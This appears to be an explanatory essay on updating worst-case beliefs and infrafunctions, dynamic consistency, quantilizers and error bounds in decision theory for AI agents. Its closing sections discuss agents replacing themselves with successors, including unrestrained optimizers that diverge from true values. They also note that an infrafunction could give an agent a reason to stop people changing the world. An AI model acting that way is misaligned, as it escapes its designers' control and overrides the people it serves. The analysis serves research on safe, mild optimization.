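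There is usually no actual bookie, but the agent still has to decide which game resembles its situation. Someone filled the urn before the draw, and the news doesn't change what is in it, so the early game is the better model. The late game would be right if an opponent could swap the remaining balls after hearing the news. The executor likewise had to judge whether anything could respond to the coin.

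### Updating only part of the set

If the early game is the right one, the agent needs an update rule that preserves its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions. The agent must update at least one distribution under which its planned choice is still best after the event. It may also update any other distribution under which that choice does at least as well.

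In the game where yellow pays 1, the planned bet is black. After "not yellow", black is at least as good a bet as red if the urn has at least 30 black balls. The largest set the agent may keep therefore contains the distributions with at least 30 black balls, which give black an updated probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Black has a worst case of 1/2 and red has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. In the game where yellow pays 0, the planned bet is red, and the agent keeps the distributions with at most 30 black balls. Red then has a worst case of 1/2 and black has a worst case of 0, so the agent bets on red as planned.

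The agent generally needs different beliefs in the two games to follow its plan in both. With only the red and black bets, it could treat the two colors as equally likely, which would make it indifferent between the bets and so able to follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this doesn't work in general by adding a third option. In our urn, suppose the agent could also take a safe bet that pays 0.6 on both red and black, with yellow paying what it did before. Neither plan changes, because the safe bet's worst case is 0.6 when yellow pays 1, less than black's 2/3, and 0.2 when yellow pays 0, less than red's 1/3. But after "not yellow", an agent that thought red and black equally likely would take the safe bet, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it expects from either color. It would stay with black only if it gave black a probability of at least 0.6, and with red only if it gave red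 at least 0.6, so no single belief works in both games.

These rules protect only the option that the agent chose. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule whose result is a set of probabilities can always preserve the agent's ranking of the options it turned down. The agent needs that ranking if its chosen option becomes unavailable.

### Storing the lost value

Appel and Kosoy preserve the whole ranking by storing the two facts that separate updating loses. They replace each probability distribution with an a-measure, which is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure. It assigns a non-negative weight to each possibility, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is a non-negative constant. If a plan earns f(x) in possibility x, with all payoffs between 0 and 1, its value under the a-measure is

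m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum, over all possibilities x, of m(x) · f(x).

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures (m, b) used to score plans. A plan's score is the lowest value it has under any a-measure in the set. The set is closed and convex, and it includes every a-measure that could be added without changing any plan's score. It is normalized so that a plan that earns 0 everywhere scores 0 and one that earns 1 everywhere scores 1. A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0.

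Suppose the agent observes an event Z, and let g be the off-branch value, which is what its plan would have earned if Z had not happened. The agent updates each a-measure by deleting the weight that m gives to possibilities outside Z and adding to b the value of g over those possibilities, weighted by m. The total weight left in m shows how well the a-measure predicted Z, and b now includes the value of the other branch.

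The agent then subtracts the same amount from every constant and divides everything by the same number, so that the scores again run from 0 to 1. Write h(f, g) for the original score of a plan that earns f if Z happens and g otherwise. The updated score of f is

[h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

The denominator is the gap between the best and worst the agent could do inside Z, given what it would have earned outside it. If this gap is 0, nothing the agent does in Z can affect its worst case, and the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined for an event of probability 0.

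The formula preserves the agent's plan because h(0, g) and h(1, g) don't depend on f, so the updated score of f is higher exactly when h(f, g) is higher. After the update, the agent therefore ranks its options in Z as it did at the start, with each option combined with g outside Z. Machina's parent does something close to this, still scoring a child's treat as part of the original toss.

For a single probability distribution μ, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. The score h(f, g) is then the expected value of f inside Z plus the expected value of g outside it. The second part is the same in all four terms, so it cancels, leaving the expected value of f inside Z divided by μ(Z), which is the ordinary conditional expectation. A Bayesian can therefore ignore the utility it would have received in the other branch, but a worst-case agent can't, because which member of its set is worst depends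 on both branches.

### The urn again

In the first game yellow pays 1, so g = 1. The distribution with probability p of black becomes an a-measure with weight 1/3 on red, weight p on black, and a constant of 2/3 − p. The bet on black is worth p + 2/3 − p, which is 2/3 for every p. The bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − p, which falls to 1/3 when p is 2/3. Since h(0, 1) is 0 and h(1, 1) is 1, rescaling leaves these values unchanged. The agent bets on black, and both bets have the same scores as at the start.

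If g = 0, every constant is 0. The bet on black is worth p, which can be 0, and the bet on red is worth 1/3. Since h(1, 0) is 1/3, rescaling raises the score for red to 1. The agent bets on red, which was its plan for the game where yellow pays 0.

The table gives the scores of the two bets after the agent hears "not yellow", with the original scores for comparison.

| Method | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|
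| Original plans, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Each distribution updated separately | 0 | 1/3 |
| Rectangular hull | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only distributions with at least 30 black balls | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update, g = 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update, g = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting g to 0 gives the closest analogy with ordinary probability, but it makes the agent ignore what would have happened outside Z. In the game where yellow pays 1, an agent that used g = 0 would drop its plan, just like one that updated each distribution separately.

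Intermediate values of g show why the constants are necessary. If yellow pays g, the black plan has a worst case of 2g/3 and the red plan 1/3, so the agent prefers black when g is above 1/2 and red when it is below. At g = 1/2 the two plans tie at 1/3. If the payoff for a correct bet is then halved to 0.5 while yellow still pays 0.5, the black plan still scores 1/3, because it pays 0.5 on both black and yellow, but the red plan's worst case falls to 1/6, which occurs when there are no yellow balls.

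No set of probability distributions could rank the bets this way after the news. Halving the stakes halves each bet's expected payoff under every distribution, so bets that tied before would still tie. With a-measures, halving the stakes halves m(f) but leaves the constant b unchanged, so the tie can break as it did in the original plans.

### Several hypotheses at once

An agent may also be uncertain between several infradistributions and give each one a prior probability. When it observes Z, it updates each infradistribution separately and averages the results, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times its gap h(1, g) − h(0, g). For an ordinary distribution, the gap is the probability of Z, so the weights are the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

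Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn is the one described above or one with exactly 30 balls of each colour. The second urn's gap is 2/3, the probability of "not yellow", whatever g is. If yellow pays 1, the first urn's gap is 1, so after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the weights are 0.6 on the first urn and 0.4 on the second. Black then scores 0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1/2 = 0.6, and red scores 0.4. If yellow pays 0, the first urn's gap is only 1/3, so its weight after the update is 1/3.

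An infradistribution with a gap of 0 gets no weight, so the agent ignores hypotheses under which nothing it does can improve its worst case, as long as its actions matter under some other hypothesis. The order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. Learning "not yellow" and then "not red", with the same off-branch values, gives the same result as learning both at once.

### Should beliefs depend on payoffs?

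These rules make an agent's updated beliefs depend on what it wanted and on events that did not happen. After "not yellow", an agent with g = 1 bets like a Bayesian who had thought the urn had no yellow balls, so it gives black a probability of 2/3. An agent with g = 0 bets like a Bayesian who had thought the urn had no black balls, so it is certain of red. Both agents have the same urn and the same evidence, so if beliefs are supposed to describe the world, the payoff for a yellow ball shouldn't affect them.

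One answer is that an updated infradistribution guides the agent's choices, given the plan it has already begun, rather than describing the urn. If someone asks the agent how likely the ball is to be red, it can still update each distribution separately and reply "between 1/3 and 1". Grünwald and Halpern likewise assess update rules separately on whether they lead to good decisions and whether they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities fit the actual frequencies. A Bayesian can use the same numbers for both purposes because g cancels, but a worst-case agent generally can't. Appel accordingly describes the gap h(1, g) − h(0, g) as a measure of how much the agent cares about Z, and as a probability only when g is 0.

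This answer separates belief from choice, but the choice still depends on a branch that didn't happen. Someone who accepts Hammond's consistency condition will say that a yellow ball that was never drawn can't be a reason to bet on black. The agent can reply that ignoring the yellow branch would lower what its plan guarantees from 2/3 to 1/3. That loss appears only when the plan is judged from the start, so the reply won't persuade a critic who gives that judgment no priority over later ones. The reply does answer the charge of instability, because that charge concerns only the standard the agent has before the news arrives.

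Some economists would accept a reversal instead. Bastianello and colleagues quote Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who think it reasonable to switch to red after the news because red has become the less ambiguous bet. These three want dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. A person might well feel this way, but an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to change itself so that it won't switch.

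The infra-Bayesian update also needs a record of g. An agent that has forgotten what a yellow ball would have paid can't tell whether to bet now on red or black. An agent that never made a plan for the other branch has the same problem if its payoff there would have depended on its own choice.

### What was already known in 1993

When Appel and Kosoy introduced infradistributions, Appel listed the dynamically consistent update among the main innovations. Kosoy has since credited it to economists, saying that the correct rule already appears in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. That paper treats beliefs as rankings of actions and has neither a-measures nor the formula for h, but she considers the result equivalent.

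Hanany and Klibanoff seem to disagree, because they list an update rule from the same 1993 paper among those that break plans. This maximum-likelihood rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn, it keeps only the distribution with no yellow balls, which made "not yellow" certain. Black then has a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3, the same as the infra-Bayesian result for g = 1. The agent therefore keeps its plan when yellow pays 1 but switches from red to black when yellow pays 0.

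The two accounts are compatible because one describes a family of rules and the other describes one member of it. Gilboa and Schmeidler considered rules that rank actions after an event by assuming some fixed outcome in the cases the event rules out. If that outcome is the one the agent's plan would have produced, the rule preserves the plan. The maximum-likelihood rule corresponds to always assuming the best possible outcome, whatever the plan was.

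Kosoy thinks the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its link to reinforcement learning and the consequences of that link, including how infra-Bayesian agents behave when others can predict their choices. She doubts that a neat update rule was essential to the project, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

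## Updating an infrafunction and the dynamic consistency theorem

A worst-case agent that is unsure what it values has the same problem as the agent that bet on the urn. After an observation, its chosen plan may look bad unless the agent remembers what the plan was worth in the branches that did not happen. Appel's update for infrafunctions stores that value in the utility functions.

### The update rule

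Suppose an agent has a set of utility functions over complete histories. It knows its environment, meaning the probability of each observation after any sequence of actions and observations. It has been following a policy, and the history so far is h.

The policy and the environment fix the probability p of reaching h. They also fix what the plan earns in all the histories that don't begin with h. For a utility function u, this off-branch value k(u) is the sum of u over those histories, each weighted by its probability. The agent replaces u with

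u_h(x) = p · u(x) + k(u),

where x is any complete history that begins with h. The new function covers only what can still happen. It scales u down by the probability of h and adds what the plan earns elsewhere under u as a constant. The updated infrafunction scores a lottery over continuations by its lowest expected value under these new functions.

An agent with one utility function could skip the update, because multiplying u by a positive p and adding k(u) changes only the unit and zero point of u. With several utility functions, p is the same for all of them but k(u) varies, so the update can change which function gives the lowest value. The less likely h was, the smaller p is, and the more the differences in k(u) matter.

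If the policy gave h no chance, p is 0 and every updated function is a constant, so all continuations tie. An agent that reaches such a history through a malfunction therefore gets no guidance from the update.

The idea behind the rule is older than infrafunctions. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* describes how to define preferences after an event E in Leonard Savage's theory. To compare two acts given E, we replace what both do outside E with the same third act, then apply the agent's original preferences. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the choice of third act doesn't matter. It does matter for a worst-case agent, which violates that principle. Appel's update uses what the agent's own policy does outside h as the third act.

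### The executor after heads

The executor can treat the coin as an observation. It sees heads or tails, each with probability 1/2, and then picks A, B or C. Its policy is "A on heads, B on tails", which scores 0.5.

Suppose the coin lands heads. On tails the executor would have picked B, which is worth 0 under u1 and 1 under u2. Tails had probability 1/2, so k(u1) is 0 and k(u2) is 0.5. The update halves both functions and adds these constants:

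| | A | B | C | Another fair toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 after heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| u2 after heads | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A is now strictly best, so the executor carries out its plan. Without the update, it would score A at 0 and want to toss again, or take C if it had no coin left. The last row of the table shows how much these changes of mind would lower the plan's score. If the executor still picks B on tails, tossing again after heads would give A only one time in four, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25. Taking C would lower it to 0.2. For a similar reason, Machina's parent can refuse the son's request for a second toss.

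In every column, the value under u2 is at least as high as the value under u1, so the worst case after heads is always u1, and u2 no longer affects the choice. This is because the tails branch already contributes half a unit under u2, and no choice after heads can put u2 behind u1 by more than that. The executor can therefore concentrate on u1, the reading of the will that gets nothing from the tails branch.

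For the rest of this problem, the executor therefore ranks every lottery as a maximizer of u1 would, whereas after tails it would have ranked them as a maximizer of u2 would. But it is still carrying out a plan that no maximizer of u1 or u2 would have chosen.

A utility function that has dropped out can affect the choice again if some option is bad enough under it. Suppose option D is also available on heads, worth 1.5 under u1 and −1 under u2. After the update, D is worth 0.75 under u1 and 0 under u2, so its worst case is 0. The executor still takes A, although D is better under u1. The value obtained on tails under u2 lets the executor partly neglect u2 on heads, but D would cancel all of that value.

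The agent may also have a reason to randomize after an update. Suppose a light shows red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, and the executor's policy picks A on green. After red, k(u1) is 0.2 and k(u2) is 0. A is worth 1 under u1 and 0 under u2, while B is worth 0.2 and 0.8. The best lottery picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, which is worth 0.5 under both functions. The executor favors B to make up for its policy of picking A on green. A 50/50 lottery would guarantee only 0.4.

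If the agent had instead tossed a fair coin after green, both constants would be 0.1, and a fair toss would also be best after red. The best choice after red therefore depends on what the agent would have done after green. Appel considers this dependence undesirable. It also occurs in the dynamically consistent update for beliefs.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Appel wants an agent with an infrafunction never to conclude that it would do better by rewriting itself to optimize something else. Theorem 3 gives a condition of this kind. Let F be the agent's original infrafunction, F_h its update after h, and G any other infrafunction. Suppose two agents follow the same policy except after h, where one maximizes F_h and the other maximizes G. The first agent's whole policy then scores at least as high under F as the second's.

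An ordinary utility function is also an infrafunction, so G can be an ordinary utility function. Replacing the agent at h with an expected utility maximizer therefore can't raise the score, though the theorem allows a tie.

The proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* takes only a few lines. Let c be the continuation that maximizes F_h, and let d be any other continuation. Write E_c[u] for the expected value of u from h onwards if the agent follows c, and E_d[u] for the same quantity under d. Since c is best under the updated infrafunction,

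the infimum over u of (p · E_c[u] + k(u)) ≥ the infimum over u of (p · E_d[u] + k(u)).

The term p · E_c[u] is the contribution to expected utility from histories that pass through h, and k(u) is the contribution from all other histories. Their sum is the expected value of u under the whole policy. The left side of the inequality is therefore F's score for the policy that continues with c, and the right side is F's score for the policy that continues with d. The inequality holds for any continuation d, including the one that maximizes G, which proves the theorem.

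The executor's table is an example of this. After heads, a maximizer of u2 would pick B. Since tails also gives B, the result would be B for certain, which scores 0 under the original infrafunction. The updated executor picks A after heads and gets 0.5.

The proof assumes that what the agent does after h can't change the probability of reaching h or the value of the other branches. It also assumes that a best continuation exists. Because F is upper-semicontinuous, a best continuation always exists if the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step.

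### How much the theorem proves

The inequality follows almost directly from the definition. The updated score of a continuation is the original score of the whole policy that contains it. So if the rest of the policy stays fixed, the continuation with the highest updated score also gives the whole policy its highest original score.

Like Machina's method, this works whatever the shape of the score. Even an optimistic agent, which scored each lottery by the higher of its expected utilities under u1 and u2, would carry out its plans if it scored each continuation by the whole policy that contains it. Theorem 3 answers the objection that the worst-case rule must make an agent abandon its plans, but because other rules pass the same test, it is no reason to adopt this one.

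The theorem compares only policies that agree outside h. Hanany and Klibanoff restrict their consistency axiom in the same way, and they explain why with the example of someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one of the events has happened, putting the whole budget on it would have paid more, but the original division may still have been right, because the other bets had value when the person made them. A fair test of consistency is whether the agent would change what it does now, with everything outside the event held fixed.

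An agent could instead keep its original infrafunction after every observation. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes work by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that takes this approach, using the same preference function before and after a lottery resolves. They need restrictions to avoid cases like the executor's, where the agent prefers a mixture at the start but would not choose one of its components later.

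### Why the result is still an infrafunction

Updating an infrafunction produces another infrafunction. The lottery over complete histories is p times the lottery over continuations, plus a remainder that doesn't change, so mixing two continuations mixes the two whole lotteries in the same proportions. F's value on that mixture is at least the weighted average of its values on the two lotteries, so F_h is concave too. F_h also inherits upper-semicontinuity from F, because a small change in the continuation makes only a small change in the whole lottery.

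By the Fundamental Theorem, F_h is then a worst case over a set of utility functions, which the update rule supplies, so the agent keeps the same kind of preference after each observation. Updating on Monday's observation and then on Tuesday's gives the same functions as updating once on both, provided the policy stays the same. Tuesday's update scales down Monday's constants along with everything else, but it also counts them in the branches that Tuesday's observation ruled out, which restores them to their full size.

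Credal sets don't have this property, since no rule that outputs a credal set can always preserve the agent's whole ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that such a rule also can't always keep the agent's choice ahead of options that were never available, or keep its strict preferences from weakening into indifference. The infrafunction update does all three for options that agree outside the event, because it gives each continuation the same score that the whole policy had at the start.

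Their counterexample to keeping the whole ranking shows what a credal set lacks. An urn holds black, red and yellow balls. The probability of black is 1/3, and the probability of red is between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, and yellow pays 1 in every option. The agent can choose any payoffs for black and red for which four times the black payoff plus three times the red payoff is at most 29. One of its best plans is 5 on black and 3 on red. At the start, it is also indifferent between two lesser options, 4 on black with 3 on red and 6.75 on black with 0 on red, which both score 2.5.

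After updating on "not yellow", a credal set uses the same distribution, the one that makes black least likely, to value every option that pays more on black than on red. Before the update, the plan tied with "4.25 on black, 4 on red" and "5.75 on black, 2 on red". For neither to be worth more than the plan now, that distribution must give black a probability of exactly 4/7. At that probability, "6.75 on black, 0 on red" is worth about 3.86 and "4 on black, 3 on red" about 3.57, although these two lesser options tied before the update.

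At the start, the worst case is an urn with few red balls if red pays more than yellow, and an urn with many if red pays less. A probability distribution over black and red cannot represent the fact that yellow pays 1, so a-measures include a constant. Utilities need no such addition, because a utility function plus a constant is still a utility function.

### When the branches fail to coordinate

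Theorem 3 takes the plan for the other branches as given. If that plan is poor, the theorem guarantees only that the continuation is the best one for that plan.

An invented example shows how much value the agent can lose this way. A fair coin lands, and the agent then takes either a risky act or a safe one. The safe act is worth 0 under both u1 and u2. On heads, the risky act is worth 2 under u1 and −1 under u2. On tails, it is worth −1 under u1 and 2 under u2. The table gives the worst-case score of each deterministic policy.

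| | Risky on tails | Safe on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky on heads | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe on heads | −0.5 | 0 |

The best policy takes the risk in both branches. But suppose the agent sees heads and believes it would have played safe on tails. Both constants are then 0, and the risky act is worth 1 under u1 and −0.5 under u2, so the agent plays safe. If it sees tails and believes it would have played safe on heads, it plays safe for the same reason. Each choice is the best reply to the other, and Theorem 3 holds in both branches, but the agent gets 0 when it could have had 0.5.

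Randomization only adds more outcomes of this kind. Suppose the agent would take the risk with probability q on tails and r on heads. Its expected utility is r − q/2 under u1 and q − r/2 under u2. Raising r increases the first and reduces the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at r = q. On heads, the agent should match the probability it expects of itself on tails. Every value of q from 0 to 1 is therefore stable, with a score of q/2.

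A maximizer of the average of u1 and u2 can't get stuck here. The risky act is worth 0.5 to it in either branch, so it takes the risky act regardless of what it would have done in the other branch. What happens after heads doesn't affect what happens after tails, so only the worst-case scoring connects the two decisions.

Quantilizers can have the same problem. Suppose a light shows red or green with equal probability, and the agent then picks from four options with apparent utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. All eight combinations of light and option are equally likely under the reference distribution, and the average error is still at most 0.1, so the errors add up to at most 0.8. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the top two options after either light, each of the four possible combinations has probability 1/4. In the worst case, the full error of 0.8 falls on one of these four and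 lowers expected utility by 0.2, so the policy scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Now suppose the agent sees red and believes that it would have taken the top option for certain on green. That combination has probability 1/2, so an error there already lowers the score by 0.4. Randomizing after red wouldn't reduce this loss, but it would lower the apparent utility. The agent's best response is to take the top option after red as well, for a total score of 0.6. If the agent expects to maximize in one branch, maximizing in the other is also best under its infrafunction, so it randomizes only as part of a plan that randomizes in both.

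Appel later discussed coordination between branches in *UDT1.01*, an essay on updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The essay treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game with the same utility function. These players can still settle into a Nash equilibrium in which none of them gains by changing their move alone, although changing moves together would help them all.

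*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who are in separate rooms with two buttons each. They each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If Alice expects Bob to press button 1, she should press button 1 too, so they may each win $100 instead of $200.

In UDT1.0, an early form of updateless decision theory, each version of the agent chooses the action that is best as judged from the start. Wei Dai, who developed the theory, assumed this would produce the best overall policy because the versions reason alike, but he then found an apparent counterexample. In the revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy at the start and follows it.

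The same remedy works for a worst-case agent. The best whole policy is always stable under the infrafunction update, because if a different continuation in some branch raised the score, the policy would not have been the best. But a stable policy need not be the best. Playing safe in both branches, for example, is stable but not optimal. The agent therefore has to optimize the policy as a whole first, and the update will then preserve that policy.

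With the risky and safe acts, the agent could forget its policy and still recover it, because taking the risk in both branches is the only best policy. The executor can't rely on this, because "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails" tie for best with a score of 0.5. If it reconstructed the first policy after heads and the second after tails, it would pick A either way and score 0. It therefore has to choose one policy before the toss and remember it, or use a tie-breaking rule that selects the same policy in both branches.

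## What the theorem leaves out about successors and limited computation

The executor has to keep to its plan after the toss, but it doesn't have to remain a worst-case agent. It could write "A on heads, B on tails" into a short program and let the program act. Theorem 3 makes no distinction between this program and the executor, because it represents a successor only by the policy it carries out. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment, finds the best continuation exactly and uses no resources to compute.

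### Successors that tie

By Theorem 3, no competitor scores higher than the updated agent, but one may tie with it. Suppose the executor chooses a successor before the toss. A successor that runs the worst-case calculation after the toss loses 0.01 under both u1 and u2 because of the time it takes, while the other successors need almost no computation.

| Successor | After heads | After tails | Score with free computation | Score with the cost |
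|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor, unchanged | A | B | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| A hard-coded copy of the plan | A | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A maximizer of the average of u1 and u2 that breaks ties by the plan | A | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A maximizer of that average that breaks every tie in favour of A | A | A | 0 | 0 |

If computation uses up nothing of value, the executor is indifferent between staying as it is and installing either of the successors that follow the plan. If it uses up even a little, the executor prefers to be replaced. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because its result that two agents with the same policy get the same score holds only when their calculations use up nothing of value.

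An executor that installs the maximizer has collapsed by its own choice. But the hard-coded copy, which doesn't maximize anything, would serve it equally well, because its only aim is to run a program that uses less computation. The maximizer also needs the whole plan as its tie-breaking rule, since the average of u1 and u2 only rules out C.

The replacement doesn't change behaviour on this problem, but it does on others, such as the menu of A and C alone. If the executor is certain the bequest is its last decision, it gives other menus no weight, so it has no objection to a successor that maximizes expected utility on every problem.

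An executor that expects surprises has more reason to stay as it is. Suppose it could wait for the toss and then become a maximizer of u1 after heads or of u2 after tails. This successor needs no tie-breaking rule, because u1 ranks A strictly first and u2 ranks B strictly first. But suppose that after heads there is a probability r that option D is also available, worth 1.5 under u1 and −1 under u2. The maximizer of u1 takes D whenever it can, which lowers the plan's score to 0.5 − 0.5r. The unchanged executor does not take D and scores 0.49, so it should stay unchanged if r is above 2%. A plan hard-coded to take A even when D is available would score 0.5, but the executor could write that plan only if it had foreseen D.

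### Plans too large to write down

A hard-coded plan must list an act for every possible history. Thirty yes-or-no observations can arrive in 2^30 sequences, about a billion, and the agent would have to work out its best act for each one in advance. A program that works out each act when it is needed has to handle only the thirty situations that actually arise. In a large problem, the agent therefore needs a successor that computes its acts as it goes, and an expected utility calculation usually takes less computing power than a worst-case one.

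The worst-case calculation can even consist of many expected utility calculations. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) starts from a procedure that takes any weighted average of the objectives and returns a solution within some factor of the best. Calling this procedure repeatedly can produce a lottery over solutions whose worst case is within the same factor of the best possible. A standard method begins with equal weights and, after each call, shifts weight towards the objectives on which the latest solution scores poorly. For the executor, the procedure might pick A, then pick B after the weight shifts to u2, and so on. Drawing at random from the resulting list is close to tossing a fair coin between A and B.

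If this takes a hundred calls, the worst-case agent does about a hundred times as much work as a maximizer that already has the right weights. But finding those weights and the correct way to break ties requires running the worst-case calculation, so the maximizer saves computation only on later decisions made while the weights remain right. The same paper shows that replacing the lottery with a single solution that has a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. The paper does give a way to do it for a broad class of statistical learning tasks.

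Approximate calculation also weakens Theorem 3. The updated score of a continuation equals the original score of the whole policy, so if the agent finds a continuation within 0.05 of the best, another policy that was still available can beat its whole policy by up to 0.05. For example, if the executor's rough calculation leads it to choose A with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45, it scores 0.45, while any successor that tosses a fair coin scores 0.5. The executor therefore gains by handing over to a better optimizer, even one with a different standard.

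### An environment the agent has misjudged

Theorem 3 assumes a known environment. An agent unsure which of several environments it is in can still use the theorem if it can assign each one a probability, because it can then treat the mixture as a single environment whose observations have averaged probabilities.

Wrong probabilities do more damage, because the update uses them to calculate the plan's value in other branches. In the earlier light example, the executor assigned red a probability of 0.8, so it picked A on green and picked A with probability 3/8 on red. If red really has a probability of 0.5, this policy is worth 0.6875 under u1 and 0.3125 under u2. A fair coin toss after either colour would have scored 0.5 under both, whatever the probability of red.

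An agent can guard against such mistakes by taking the worst case over a set of environments as well as a set of utility functions. The proof of Theorem 3 still works if the agent stores a separate probability p and off-branch value k(u) for each pair of environment and utility function. But the agent must then store more and solve a larger worst-case problem.

### The objection to the error bound

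The main published objection to Appel's account of stability came from a commenter on the 2023 post that introduced infrafunctions. Appel assumes that the true utility function g differs from the apparent one f by at most ε on average under the reference distribution ν. The commenter argued that this assumption accounts for nearly all of the stability, because an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the bound holds.

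Suppose a quantilizer chooses a whole policy at the start and then follows it. If a policy builds an optimizer that scores well under f but very badly under g, the error on that policy is large. The policy's probability under ν must therefore be small, or the average error would exceed ε. A quantilizer never makes a policy more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under ν, so it will rarely choose this one. This argument works without a worst-case calculation or an update rule.

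The bound is hard to satisfy, though. Suppose the quantilizer samples from the top 1% of plans. Suppose also that plans that build an unrestrained optimizer have a total reference probability of 0.001, that all rank in the top 1%, and that each has a true utility 1,000 below its apparent utility. These plans make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time and loses 100 in expectation. They also contribute 0.001 · 1,000 = 1 to the average error, so ε must be at least 1.

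A worst-case agent with the correct ε would be very cautious. The Lp Ball Theorem subtracts 100ε from the score of a lottery that samples from the top 1%. The correct ε here is at least 1, so the theorem subtracts at least 100. If all apparent utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent with ε = 1 does best by sampling from the whole of ν, so it only imitates. If its designer sets ε to 0.001 instead, the theorem subtracts only 0.1 for sampling from the top 1%, although the real expected loss is still 100. For ε = 0.01 to be correct, the dangerous plans would need a reference probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

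The commenter doubted that any simple reference distribution would make policies that build new optimizers so rare. Building a new optimizer is a natural way to do a difficult task, and a simple distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate these policies from the rest. They may therefore hold most of the probability near the top of the ranking.

This doesn't affect Theorem 3, because the theorem holds for any set of utility functions. But an agent can satisfy the theorem and be stable even if the set it guards against doesn't contain the true utility function.

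### Where a bound could come from

Another reader replied that ν could describe the behaviour of an agent already known to be acceptably safe, such as people working through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so their actions wouldn't include "rewrite yourself to stop quantilizing", but they might still include "build a successor". If ν gave equal probability to building a quantilizer and building a plain maximizer, this reader saw no reason why a quantilizer would choose to build the quantilizer.

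The reader also noticed that every quantilizer acts as if it believed some error bound, which seems to imply that every quantilizer is stable. Yet if ν always selected an action that turned the agent into something else, the quantilizer would select it too. The commenter agreed that one can't just assume the bound, and asked how anyone could know that the reference agent was safe without running it many times, including in its most dangerous behaviour. A plan with probability 0.001 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred runs. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 runs, and the plan loses 1,000 if it appears.

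Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests choosing how hard a quantilizer optimizes from a generalization bound on its estimate of what people value. A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a learned model does on new cases than on the cases it learned from. Using one would give ε some evidence instead of leaving it as an assumption. However, such bounds normally require the new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and if very rare plans can cause very large losses, the bounds are loose unless the sample is large.

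The reader was also unsure whether quantilizing one step at a time gives the same behaviour as an infrafunction over a whole episode. It does if the agent draws each action from the whole-episode quantilizer's distribution, given its actions so far, as the commenter had proposed, but not if it quantilizes afresh at every step. Sampling once from the top half of all plans makes any plan at most twice as likely as it was under ν. Sampling from the top half of the available actions at each of ten steps can make one sequence 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. For a given ε, the bound on expected loss then grows from 2ε to 1,024ε.

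### Drawing boundaries

Despite the objection, the commenter liked infrafunctions as a way to describe the goals of agents that optimize mildly. The commenter proposed drawing simple, conservative boundaries around unfamiliar plans and states of the world, and letting the worst case be much worse beyond them. Simple boundaries would be easier to learn from a few examples or an abstract description, and harder for an optimizer to exploit.

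Suppose the designer draws a boundary around all plans that look like building an optimizer. Inside the boundary, the agent's set allows the true utility to be 1,000 below the apparent utility, while the average error outside is at most 0.001. Every 1% of probability the agent puts on plans inside the boundary lowers its score by 10, so it stays outside. It can still sample from the top 1% of the remaining plans, which lowers its score by only 0.1.

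The boundary has to include nearly all of the dangerous plans. If it misses one in ten, the plans outside it contribute 0.1 to the average error, and sampling from the top 1% can lose 10. The figure of 0.001 is correct only if the boundary includes 99.9% of the dangerous plans, by probability under ν. Including harmless plans too only makes the agent give up some apparent utility, which is a reason to draw the boundary generously.

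A designer could get a similar effect by removing these plans from ν. The commenter thought the infrafunction was a better place for the information, because it lets the designer vary how hard the agent optimizes in different regions. An infrafunction over histories also covers what a successor does, provided it treats the acts of the agent and its successors alike or becomes more pessimistic in unfamiliar states. When the agent considers building a particular optimizer, it can then calculate that doing so would turn out badly. With an infrafunction defined only over policies, this calculation can't be left until then, because proving the error bound already requires calculating the consequences of most policies.

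If an infrafunction over histories gives unfamiliar states of the world low scores, the agent has a reason to stop people from bringing them about. The commenter thought this was unavoidable for infrafunctions over histories. A boundary on the agent's own policies gives it no such reason, as long as interfering with people would itself cross the boundary.

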